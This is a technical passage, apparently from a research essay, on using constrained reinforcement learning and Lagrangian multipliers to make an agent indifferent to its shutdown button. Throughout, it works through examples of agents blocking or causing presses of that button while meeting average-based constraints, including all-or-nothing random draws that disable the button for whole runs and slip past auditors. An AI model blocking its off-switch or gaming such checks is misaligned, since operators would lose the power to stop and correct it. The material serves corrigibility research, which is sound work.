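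In variant B, no multiplier makes Leave the best action. Prevent scores highest if the reward for a press is below 11.25, and Press scores highest if it is above. At 11.25 they tie at 7.75, while Leave scores 7. The compensatory reward is still 10, because a press still lowers the agent's return by 10 whichever action it took. With that reward, the agent chooses Prevent for the dust cover, as any agent indifferent to the button would, and the probability of a press falls to 0.1.

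The two amounts differ by 1.25, which is the amount needed to offset the dust cover. Adding the constraint to an agent that already receives the compensatory reward gives a multiplier of −1.25, at which Prevent and Press are both worth 10.75. The constrained agent in variant B is therefore 1.25 better off whenever somebody presses the button. The multiplier has replaced an incentive to prevent presses with a smaller incentive to cause them, which is needed to raise the probability of a press back to 0.3.

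The general pattern is easier to see if the return of an action is split into parts:

return = constant − k × press probability + g

Here k is the agent's stake, the amount it loses from a press, and g is any benefit of the action that doesn't depend on the button. Compensation gives the agent a reward of k per press, so it maximises g. The constraint fixes the press probability, so the k term is the same for every policy that complies, and the agent maximises g among those policies. The multiplier equals the compensatory reward if g is the same for every action, and differs from it otherwise.

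One strength of the constraint is that k doesn't affect which constrained policy is best, as long as k is constant. If a press reduced the agent's reward by 1,000 instead of 10, the compensating reward in variant B would rise to 1,001.25, but the best policy would still be the same mixture of Prevent and Press. It would also be the same if a press didn't reduce the agent's reward at all.

Penalizing the absolute size of each shift makes Leave the best action in variant B when the multiplier is above 15 per unit of probability. But this makes the agent averse to shifting the probability, not indifferent to it. With a multiplier of 20, the agent would give up to 4 units of return to avoid shifting the probability by 0.2. Even in variant A, the multiplier of 10 that makes Prevent tie with Leave lowers the score of Press to −5, because the agent both loses its reward and incurs the penalty for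 the shift.

### When the stake changes from case to case

The stake is rarely constant. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are routine and return 2 if nobody presses the button, while the other half are valuable and return 18. Either kind returns 0 if someone presses it, and Leave, Prevent and Press have the same press probabilities as before. The compensatory reward is 2 in a routine job and 18 in a valuable one, so the agent has no incentive to prevent or cause a press in either.

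A single multiplier adds the same reward for a press in routine and valuable jobs. At any added reward between 2 and 18, the agent presses its own button in routine jobs and blocks it in valuable ones, which gives an average press probability of 0.5. To bring the average down to 0.3, the added reward has to fall to 2, where the agent is indifferent to presses in routine jobs. The best policy then blocks the button in every valuable job, with a press probability of 0.1, and has a press probability of 0.5 in routine jobs. It returns 8.6 on average, against 7 for always choosing Leave. This policy meets the constraint exactly, but the operators lose most of their control over valuable jobs, where a press reduces the agent's return the most.

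Timing has the same effect. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each of ten steps, the agent loses 10 from a press at the start and 1 from a press just before the last step. If the agent receives a fixed reward of 5 for a press, it gains by preventing early presses and inviting late ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by making the payment a function of the whole history up to the moment the reward changes. This makes the payment more precise, but someone has to estimate what the agent would have earned without the change. They say the estimate should use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, because the agent's incentives depend on what it expects. If the agent expects to lose 18 and receives 16, it still has a stake of 2. A multiplier doesn't require this estimate, because it uses only a measured press probability and a target.

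Giving each state its own multiplier combines some of the advantages of both. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) used a neural network for this before Zhang and colleagues did. With a target of 0.3 in each kind of job, the multipliers in the example would be −2 and −18, the same as the compensatory rewards. (Both methods use limits that a cost may not exceed, so their multipliers are never negative. A version for the button would have to allow either sign.)

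For this to work, the state has to record everything that affects the stake, such as the value of the job, the time remaining and any windfall the agent has received. Each kind of situation also needs its own target and data, so checking a tolerance of 0.02 takes thousands of episodes for routine jobs and thousands more for valuable ones. A network can share data between similar states, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can also spread a heavy penalty from a dangerous state to safe ones nearby. State-dependent multipliers also do nothing about side benefits. Variant B has only one state, with a multiplier of −11.25, and Leave is still not the best action.

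The multipliers could also show operators which situations to watch more closely. Zhang and colleagues report that their learned multipliers reliably identify risky states. Multipliers on the press probability would similarly identify the situations in which the agent has most to gain from interfering.

### Does the motive matter?

The people with the button want the agent not to interfere. If its policy is fixed and runs only in the conditions in which people tested it, they can judge it by its behaviour and ignore the incentives behind it. Carey and Everitt's case for conditions on behaviour, which people can test without access to the agent's internals, supports this view. The test must examine more than an average, though, because the mixture in variant B has a perfect average. Stradi and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where avoiding one collision does not repair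 an earlier crash.

The reply is weaker when conditions change. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition is itself about behaviour, but it applies to any request set from outside, including in situations that may never arise on their own. An agent's motive matters for much the same reason, because it helps predict what the agent will do in untested situations.

Suppose an agent learns a multiplier of −10 in variant A. Its designers then move it to jobs with a different value but keep the payment fixed at 10.

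| Return of an unpressed run | Leave | Prevent | Press | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | Press |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All tie |
| 20 | 17 | 19 | 11 | Prevent |

If the agent is a fixed policy that learned to choose Leave, and the new jobs look the same to it, it will keep choosing Leave and the wrong multiplier will do no harm. If it plans with the adjusted reward, or keeps learning from it, it will start blocking the button when jobs become more valuable and pressing it when they become less valuable. A compensatory reward recalculated for each job would be 20 or 5, and the agent would remain indifferent as long as the estimates were right. But a compensatory reward that designers computed once and left at 10 would fail in the same way as the multiplier.

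Experiments have shown this failure with other constraints. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning a safety rule from an expert's behaviour and using it in a new environment. One learns a penalty to add to the reward, which merges the multiplier and the cost into a single number. The other learns only the cost and solves the constrained problem again there.

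In the paper's illustration, an unsafe path is worth 2 and a safe path 1. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the unsafe path to 0.5, so the agent takes the safe one. In a new environment where the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe path 0.5, the same penalty lowers the unsafe path only to 1, so the agent takes it. The experiments trained agents in four gridworlds, then transferred the learned rules to versions where reaching the goal was worth 2 to 15 times as much and random moves were twice as common. The transferred penalties produced unsafe policies, while agents that solved the constrained problem again with the transferred costs learned to avoid the forbidden squares.

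Those squares were off limits entirely. For constraints with a positive budget, Yue and colleagues say that a transferred cost no longer guarantees safety, though it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a fixed penalty. A limit on the average press probability is closer to this positive-budget case. In practice, a designer should carry the constraint to the new environment and relearn the multiplier there.

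The right multiplier can vary widely between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The largest that kept the agent's return above 75% of what it earned with no penalty was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two. The method therefore keeps updating the multiplier after deployment. On average, the multiplier peaked within three episodes on four of the tasks and around the tenth on the fifth. An agent with a shutdown button would probably adapt much more slowly, since the button isn't pressed in most episodes.

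Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also keep updating the multiplier after training. They train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, so the agent can change its behaviour as soon as the multiplier changes. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen short of its constraints. In variant B, each run with Prevent leaves the expected number of presses 0.2 below target and raises the multiplier, until it passes 11.25 and the agent switches to Press. A run with Press puts the expected number 0.6 above target and lowers the multiplier. Over time this reproduces the cancelling mixture, with about three runs of Prevent for every run of Press.

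## Why the best constrained policy may have to randomise

In variant B of the button example, the best policy that keeps the probability of a press at 0.3 chooses Prevent three times in four and Press otherwise. An agent without a constraint never needs to randomise. If it mixes two actions in some state, its expected return is an average of the two actions' expected returns, so it does at least as well by always taking the better one. Doing this in every state gives an optimal deterministic policy.

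The argument fails under a constraint because taking the better action every time may violate the constraint. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a vehicle that has two possible routes. Path A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure, while path B has an expected cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance of failure. If the limit on failure is 1%, a vehicle that always uses the same route must take A. A vehicle that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin fails 1% of the time, at an expected cost of 15. This reduction of 5 in expected cost equals the duality gap of the problem without randomisation, and Ono and colleagues prove that the two are equal in general.

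They also explain why randomness helps even though the vehicle has no opponent to outguess. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who never reacts, a fixed choice does as well as a random one. But in a constrained problem, the objective and the constraint conflict, rather like two opposing players.

### How much randomness a constraint adds

The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat sides, and deterministic policies sit at its corners. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so without a constraint it is highest at a corner. A constraint cuts the solid and can create new corners partway along its edges, where the agent mixes two deterministic policies. In the button example, the solid is a triangle with Leave, Prevent and Press at its corners. The line where the press probability is 0.3 runs from the Leave corner to a point on the opposite edge, a quarter of the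 way from Prevent to Press. In variant B, the return is 7 at the Leave end of this line and 7.75 at the other.

At each new corner, the number of state-action pairs with a positive frequency is at most the number of equations, which limits how much the policy can randomise. The occupancy measure has one equation per state, and each cost limit that the agent exactly reaches adds one more. With 50 states and one such limit, at most 51 pairs have a positive frequency. An agent that visits all 50 states takes at least one action in each, so it can randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

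Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. They also proved that some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step, whereas a policy that follows the same random rule on every visit to a state may randomise forever.

One extra action is enough for the no-shift condition, even though it has both a floor and a ceiling. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a sharper bound by counting only independent constraints that bind at the optimum. The press probability can be at both its floor and its ceiling only if the tolerance is zero, and then both constraints fix the same quantity, so they count as one. If the designer instead sets a separate target in each of 50 states, the best policy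 may have to randomise in all 50.

### The best policy that does not randomise

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random to show why designers might want a deterministic policy. But the best deterministic policy can be much harder to find than the best randomised one. Suppose an agent meets three situations in every run and can gain reward in each by blocking the shutdown button. The budget for the total shift in the probability that the button is pressed is 0.04.

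| Situation | Gain from blocking | Shift in press probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.03 |
| B | 3 | 0.02 |
| C | 3 | 0.02 |

An agent that can randomise only has to rank the situations by gain per unit of shift. It always blocks in A, then uses the remaining 0.01 of the budget to block in B half the time, for a total gain of 6.5. It randomises only in B, which is within the bound for one constraint. If the agent can't randomise, blocking in A leaves too little budget for B or C, so its best choice is to block in B and C instead, for a gain of 6. Ranking the situations no longer finds the best policy, and the number of combinations to compare doubles with each added situation.

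This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the knapsack problem to prove that finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on the probability of overspending is NP-hard, even when the environment is fully known and has no chance events. Feinberg had proved hardness for constrained discounted problems in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), by showing that they include the problem of deciding whether a route can visit every point of a network exactly once and return to its start.

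McMahan's 2024 algorithm handles one limit on expected cost and comes within any chosen margin of the best deterministic return in polynomial time, which settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. It finds the lowest cost at which the agent can reach each level of return, and rounds the levels so that there are few enough to check. The bound on its running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps in a run, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by 128.

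With two or more constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard in general. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) shows that polynomial time is enough if the policy may exceed each budget slightly. The outlook for the no-shift condition is encouraging, because a deterministic baseline already meets the floor and the ceiling. The designer only has to look for a better policy, and a small excess only widens the tolerance a little.

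An agent doesn't need to randomise if its total cost must stay within budget at all times in every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that some deterministic policy then does as well as any random one. If the agent chooses between actions at random, every action it might pick has to respect the budget, so it can take the best one instead. Finding an optimal deterministic policy is still NP-complete, even with one state and two actions.

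### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a monitoring problem to show how little we can learn about the policy from a multiplier. An agent moves between three regions. From R0 it can go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. One optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each region.

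With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

| Multipliers | What the agent does to maximise its adjusted reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spends half its time in R0, which leaves too little for R1 and R2 together |
| The larger one above 1 | Stays for good in a region with the larger multiplier |
| One equal to 1, the other below | Never visits the region with the smaller multiplier |
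| Both equal to 1 | Anything at all |

Only the last row allows the policy the designer wants, but in that row every policy earns exactly 1 per step, including one that never leaves R1. So although the multipliers are correct, they give the agent no reason to prefer the policy the designer wants.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why such ties are common. Once the multipliers are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem, so at least one deterministic policy is among the best. At the optimal multipliers, the constrained optimum is also among the best. If that optimum has to randomise, it therefore ties with a deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained problem. This is why Prevent and Press tie in variant B, where only the three-to-one mixture of them meets the target.

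The proportions have to come from the constraint. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) narrows down the multiplier by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, then mixes the best deterministic policies at the two ends of the range so that the average meets the target. In variant B, the two ends give Prevent and Press, so the agent should choose Press with probability (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. This method works well when the best policy at each multiplier can be calculated exactly, which requires a model of the environment.

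### How the agent spends its budget

The best policy may still randomise if the designer charges for the absolute size of each shift, which is 0 for Leave, 0.2 for Prevent and 0.6 for Press. In variant B, Prevent earns 3 more than Leave, or 15 per unit of shift, while Press earns less than Leave and costs more. With a budget of 0.02, the agent spends everything on Prevent, which it can afford in 0.02 / 0.2 = 10% of runs:

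Expected return = 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3

| Budget | How often the agent chooses Prevent | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 7 |
| 0.02 | 10% of runs | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 50% of runs | 8.5 |
| 0.2 or more | Always | 10 |

The multiplier is 15 for every budget between 0 and 0.2. With that multiplier, Prevent scores 10 − 15 × 0.2 = 7, the same as Leave, so an agent that blocks the button in 1% of runs scores the same as one that blocks it in 99%. Small errors in the multiplier have large effects. At 14.9 the agent always chooses Prevent, which uses ten times a budget of 0.02, and at 15.1 it always chooses Leave.

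An optimal agent deliberately uses up its budget of 0.02, even if the designer thinks of it as a margin for error. In 1,000 runs it blocks the button in 100, which prevents about 20 presses. It also blocks the button where doing so gains it the most reward. For the agent whose jobs are half routine, worth 2 each, and half valuable, worth 18, Prevent gains 0.4 in a routine job and 3.6 in a valuable one for the same shift of 0.2. The agent therefore uses its whole budget on valuable jobs, blocking the button in a fifth of them.

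With a budget of zero, any multiplier above 15 makes the agent choose Leave, so there is no tie and the agent doesn't need to randomise. A designer who can calculate the shifts exactly could get the same result without learning a multiplier, by forbidding every action with a cost above zero.

### Drawing once, at every step or in turn

An agent can achieve the same average by sampling an action at every step, by drawing one policy at the start of each run, or by alternating on a fixed schedule. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls a policy with a single initial draw a "mixing policy" and cites Altman's proof that such policies are enough to reach the constrained optimum. Conversely, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) notes that for every mixture of deterministic policies, some step-by-step policy produces the same distribution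 of total costs, though it may have to take past costs into account. A memoryless step-by-step policy can match the mixture's average cost while its individual runs look very different from the mixture's.

Suppose a run has ten moments at which the agent can block the button, and the budget allows one block per run on average.

| How the agent spends the budget | Runs with at least one block | Runs blocked throughout | Runs an auditor must watch for a 95% chance of seeing a block |
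|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with probability 0.1 at each moment | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 3 |
| Draws once and blocks all ten moments in a tenth of runs | 10% | 10% | 29 |
| Blocks the fifth moment of every run | 100% | None | 1 |

Operators are worst off when the agent makes a single random draw at the start of each run, because one run in ten then has no working button from start to finish. In the other two cases, someone who cannot use the button at one moment can probably use it at the next. The blocked runs are also the hardest to catch, because the other 90% show no fault. The fixed schedule is easy to catch unless the auditor always looks at the wrong moment, so auditors should choose at random what to inspect.

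The difference grows if the agent runs indefinitely. An agent that draws once, and then blocks the button forever with probability 0.1, meets a limit of 10% on the expected share of blocked moments, but in one deployment out of ten the button never works. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compared limits on the expected average with limits that the long-run average must meet in every run with probability one, and found that the best policies differ in many problems. An agent that blocks the button every tenth moment meets both limits. The monitoring problem also has a solution that doesn't need randomness. An agent that repeats the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 spends exactly a third of its time in each region, though it has to remember where it has just been.

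*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, which bounds the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach. Suppose the bound is 0.1 blocks per remaining moment. After an agent that drew "block" has blocked the first moment, its expected number of further blocks is nine. The rule allows only 0.9, so it excludes that agent's policy. The agent that blocks with probability 0.1 at each moment still complies, because this rule, like the weaker one, limits an average.

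Under this rule, the best policy may need memory. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. Their algorithm for policies with memory runs in polynomial time and violates each bound by at most a small chosen amount.

The agent also has to follow the result of the random draw. If the draw in variant B comes up Press, the agent could get 9 more reward by ignoring it and choosing Prevent. At the optimal multiplier the two actions tie, so the agent has no incentive either to follow the draw or to ignore it. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found a related problem in which the only optimal policy under a constraint on expected frequencies can violate Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits that apply to every run avoid this violation.

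Schmid and colleagues found that optimal policies may also violate a constraint on purpose. In one of their examples, a fishery maximises its catch over 100 steps while keeping a 75% chance that the stock never falls below 13 units. Once the stock has fallen below that level, further fishing cannot change whether the constraint was met in that run, so the optimal policy catches all the remaining fish. It catches 130 units, against 122 for a method that penalises every step below the limit. Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies may be "controversial" in many applications.

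The no-shift condition has the same weakness if it counts only the first press and the run continues afterwards. An agent that people stop and then restart could block every later press in that run without penalty. This loophole disappears if the run ends at the first press and a restart counts as a new run.

### Auditing and greedy decoding

A single block proves a violation if the rule is never to block the button, but not if the agent may block it 10% of the time. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, an auditor would then need about 320 decisions to tell a rate of 15% from the permitted 10%. An auditor who can see the policy's action probabilities can read off the rate for any given state, and a saved random seed makes it possible to replay a simulated run exactly. These records would not show whether the permitted rate was a good idea.

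Designers can also remove the randomness before deployment. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that real applications often demand deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. Their method adds noise during training to help the agent explore, either to each action or to the policy's parameters, and switches it off at the end. They prove that under certain conditions this converges to the best deterministic policy.

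A policy that randomises to meet its constraint is different. The simplest way to make it deterministic is to always take its most probable action, and the effect depends on the policy:

- The cancelling mixture of 75% Prevent and 25% Press becomes Prevent every time. The press probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the agent violates the constraint.
- The policy that spends a budget of 0.02 becomes Leave every time. The agent gives up 0.3 of return and stops interfering.
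- The policy that spends a budget of 0.15 chooses Prevent in 75% of runs, so it becomes Prevent every time and exceeds its budget.

Language models usually write by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time according to its probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, raises a further difficulty because these tokens may not lead to the most probable action. Suppose a model starts 40% of its answers with a word that leads to Leave, and 30% with each of two words that lead to Prevent. It chooses Prevent 60% of the time when it samples and never when it decodes greedily. If the words led to the opposite actions, it would choose Prevent 40% of the time when sampling and always when decoding greedily.

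A designer should therefore measure the press probability with the decoding settings the deployed model will use, and again if those settings change. This matters even more for DReST, a rival method that deliberately trains agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs.

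## Why primal-dual training oscillates and what steadies it

In variant B of the button example, the best policy that meets the constraint chooses Prevent in three runs out of four and Press in the fourth. Ordinary primal-dual training alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier λ and adding η (C(π) − 0.3) to λ. This brings λ close to the right value, but training never settles on the best policy.

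Suppose the step size η is 5, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and training always finds the best policy for the current λ. That policy is Prevent when λ is above −11.25 and Press when it is below. Each Prevent changes λ by 5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −1, and each Press changes it by 5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = +3.

| Update | Multiplier | Best action | Press probability | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Prevent | 0.1 | −1 |
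| 2 to 11 | −1 to −10 | Prevent | 0.1 | −2 to −11 |
| 12 | −11 | Prevent | 0.1 | −12 |
| 13 | −12 | Press | 0.9 | −9 |
| 14 | −9 | Prevent | 0.1 | −10 |
| 15 | −10 | Prevent | 0.1 | −11 |
| 16 | −11 | Prevent | 0.1 | −12 |
| 17 | −12 | Press | 0.9 | −9 |

From update 13, the same four steps repeat forever. Over each cycle, the press probability averages 0.3 and the return averages 7.75, the same as for the best mixture. But a designer who stops training at a random point in the cycle has a three-in-four chance of saving a policy that always blocks the button and a one-in-four chance of saving one that always presses it.

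A smaller step size narrows the cycle but doesn't end it. With η at 0.5, the multiplier takes 113 updates to reach −11.3 and then moves between −11.0 and −11.3, still with three Prevents for every Press. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, trace the difficulty to ties between policies, which give the dual function a corner. In variant B, the slope is 0.2 on one side of −11.25 and −0.6 on the other. Each update is proportional to the slope, which doesn't shrink near the corner, so the multiplier keeps stepping over it.

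### Good averages and bad final policies

Each update adds η times the violation to the multiplier, so the sum of all violations so far equals the multiplier's net change divided by η. In the example, the multiplier never goes below −12, so the violations never add up to more than 12 / 5 = 2.4 in size. After 1,000 updates, the average press probability is therefore within 2.4 / 1,000 = 0.0024 of the target.

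Most guarantees for primal-dual training are about averages of this kind. They apply to a mixture that picks at random among all the policies that training passed through. Lu and colleagues object that a designer would have to store all of them, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random pick. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that one has to average the policies themselves, not the weights of their neural networks, and that this average is hard to describe compactly. A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy at the end of training, which is the one designers normally deploy.

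Measures of safety during training can hide the cycle in the same way. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, measure violation as a signed sum, so a surplus at one time cancels a violation at another. Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use a stricter count that gives no credit for a surplus. Under the no-shift condition, a shift in either direction is a violation, so the strict count adds up absolute shifts. Each cycle contributes 3 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, so 1,000 updates give a total of about 300, while the signed total stays within 2.4. If real operators supervise the training, the strict count is closer to what they experience. When an algorithm keeps cycling, its strict total grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a guarantee of slower growth rules the cycle out.

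### Delay and overshoot

The hand-run example understates the oscillation because its policy responds to each new multiplier at once. A neural network needs time to relearn its behaviour, and the multiplier keeps changing in the meantime. If the policy is always the best one for the multiplier of four updates earlier, the multiplier swings between −16 and +2 instead of between −12 and −9. The agent blocks the button for 18 updates in a row, then presses it for the next six. At +2 the multiplier has the wrong sign, so it penalises presses when it should reward them.

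Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured such a delay in their monitoring problem. At about episode 382,000 of a 400,000-episode primal-dual run, one multiplier passed the value at which the agent should have changed regions, but the policy did not change until about episode 390,000. The multiplier overshot further than it did when the policy could respond immediately.

Stooke and colleagues (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost in a simulated robot task. This lag is typical of integral control, in which a controller responds to the running total of past errors. The multiplier changes fastest when the violation is largest and reverses only after the violation has fallen to zero, by which time it has overshot.

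Even without delay, two quantities whose updates depend on each other can spiral away from the solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a simple case whose solution is x = y = 0. If each step adds 0.1y to x and subtracts 0.1x from y, using the old values of both, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times its starting value.

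Designers can update the multiplier more slowly so the policy has time to adapt, but the right rate is hard to find. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) set the multiplier's learning rate to a thirtieth of the rate for the network that predicts cost. Lagrangian methods were sensitive to this setting, and Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a multiplier network, oscillated especially strongly.

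The same issue arises when training language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) alternates between updating a language model and updating its multiplier, and estimates the cost with a moving average, which smooths out noise but adds more delay. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model exceeded its cost limit and fell once the model was below it. That run lasted only 20 steps of 16 examples each, too short to show whether the multiplier would have settled or started to cycle.

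### A multiplier that can only rise

A different failure occurs when the cost is never negative and the budget is zero. The update then adds η times a nonnegative number, so the multiplier can never fall. The constraint that measures cost as the absolute size of each shift and allows no shift has this problem.

In variant B, that multiplier only has to exceed 15 to make Leave the best action. Suppose the agent keeps choosing Prevent in 1% of runs because it is exploring. With η at 5, each update adds 5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the multiplier, or 100 after 10,000 updates. Measurement noise raises it faster. Comparing two sets of 100 runs produces a false shift of about 0.05, which adds 0.25 per update, or 250 after 1,000 updates. At a multiplier of 250, an agent would give up 2.5 units of return to avoid a shift of one percentage point, and might refuse useful work because it slightly affects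 how often people intervene.

The multiplier networks of Zhang, Yang and colleagues can ratchet upward in the same way. In one version of their method, the target for each state is the old multiplier plus a positive multiple of the expected future violations. Because these violations cannot be negative, the target is never lower than the old multiplier, though the network's output may still fall if later training overwrites what it learned.

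Designers can cap the multiplier, but the cap has to be high enough to enforce the constraint. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that its method gets closer to the safest policy as the cap grows without limit, and derives a finite cap above which reducing cost takes priority over any gain in reward. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, a smallest cost difference of 1 and a smallest event probability of 0.01, the formula puts that cap at about 27,000. A small positive budget above the noise level also lets the multiplier fall again, though the agent will then use up that budget.

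### Correcting the multiplier earlier

Stooke and colleagues proposed replacing integral control with PID control, a standard method in engineering, which calculates the multiplier from three terms:

λ = K_I × (sum of violations so far) + K_P × (current violation) + K_D × (latest change in violation)

The designer chooses the three K's. Ordinary primal-dual training has only the first term. The second term makes the multiplier respond to a violation immediately, and the third makes it respond to the trend. In the robot task, PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit.

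Without the third term, the rule is called PI control. With g for the violation and t for the number of the update, it becomes:

new λ = λ + η g_t + ω (g_t − g_{t−1})

Suppose an agent still presses its own button too often, but the violation has fallen from 0.06 to 0.04. With η at 5 and ω at 10, the ordinary update adds 0.2 to the multiplier and the correction subtracts 0.2, so the multiplier stops rising before the violation reaches zero. This reduces the overshoot.

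PID control cannot fix the hand-run example, because the best policy is pure Prevent or pure Press at every multiplier except the one where they tie exactly. The method helps when the policy changes gradually, but it also passes measurement noise on to the multiplier. With 20 episodes per update and a true press probability of 0.3, the difference between two successive measurements has a standard deviation of 0.14, so with an ω of 10, chance alone moves the multiplier by about 1.4 per update. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite evidence that PID control often does no better than the ordinary update in practice.

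*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another method from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything that changes the cost, apart from the multiplier, as a disturbance, keeps a running estimate of it, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. It also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the budget, so a large violation early in training doesn't produce a huge multiplier. For a shutdown button, this would let an agent that starts out blocking presses stop gradually instead of immediately. Starting training from the baseline policy avoids this gradual transition, because the agent then begins at the final target.

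The ADRC analysis assumes limits on how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost and on how fast the disturbance changes. If the running estimate adapts quickly enough for those limits, it is provably more accurate than integral control, and under a further condition it also lags less. The proof concerns the cost signal, so in principle it covers neural networks, but a designer would have to guess the limits. The proof doesn't guarantee that the final policy is the best one that meets the constraint.

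### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation:

L = R(π) − λ (C(π) − 0.3) − (c / 2) (C(π) − 0.3)²

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. In variant B, this breaks the tie at the optimal multiplier of −11.25.

| Policy | Shift in press probability | L without the penalty | L with c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 7 | 7 |
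| Prevent | −0.2 | 7.75 | 5.75 |
| Press | +0.6 | 7.75 | −10.25 |
| 75% Prevent, 25% Press | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The mixture is now the only best policy, so training can converge to it. The shift begins at −0.11 and shrinks by 5% with each update if λ starts at 0, η is 5, and the policy is always the best one for the current multiplier.

With c at 100, an agent that cannot randomise settles on Leave, which is its best action for every multiplier between −40 and −5. Starting from 0, the multiplier falls by 1 with each Prevent until it passes −5. The agent then switches to Leave, which violates nothing, so the multiplier stops moving. Without the penalty, no multiplier makes Leave the best action. The penalty has to apply to the press probability of the whole policy. An agent that can alternate between shifts on a fixed schedule could still cancel one shift against another.

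*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that PI control achieves the same thing indirectly. For equality constraints, such as an exact target for the press probability, PI control and gradient training on the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of policies if ω equals c and the starting multipliers match. For inequality constraints, the two methods take different paths but can settle at the same solutions.

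Their result allows for the irregular objectives of neural networks. If ω is large enough and the learning rates are small enough, training that starts near a well-behaved local solution converges to it. The result does not guarantee that training will get near such a solution, and the ω required depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. Too large an ω slows training. The equivalence also assumes one gradient step on the policy for each update of the multiplier. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, takes many steps on each batch of data, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself in such cases.

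Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply the quadratic penalty to multiplier networks, where oscillation has two further causes. A network can spread penalties to safe states, and it can lose the penalty it learned for a dangerous state once the agent stops visiting that state. Their method calculates a target multiplier for each state and trains the network to reproduce it, because adjusting the weights directly would distort the step size. They prove that the multipliers converge, and that any policy the training converges to is optimal and meets the constraint. The proof covers a version of the algorithm that finds the best policy exactly in every round, which neural network training can only approximate. They also consider only deterministic policies, so their guarantee doesn't cover the mixture in variant B.

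### Regularised training

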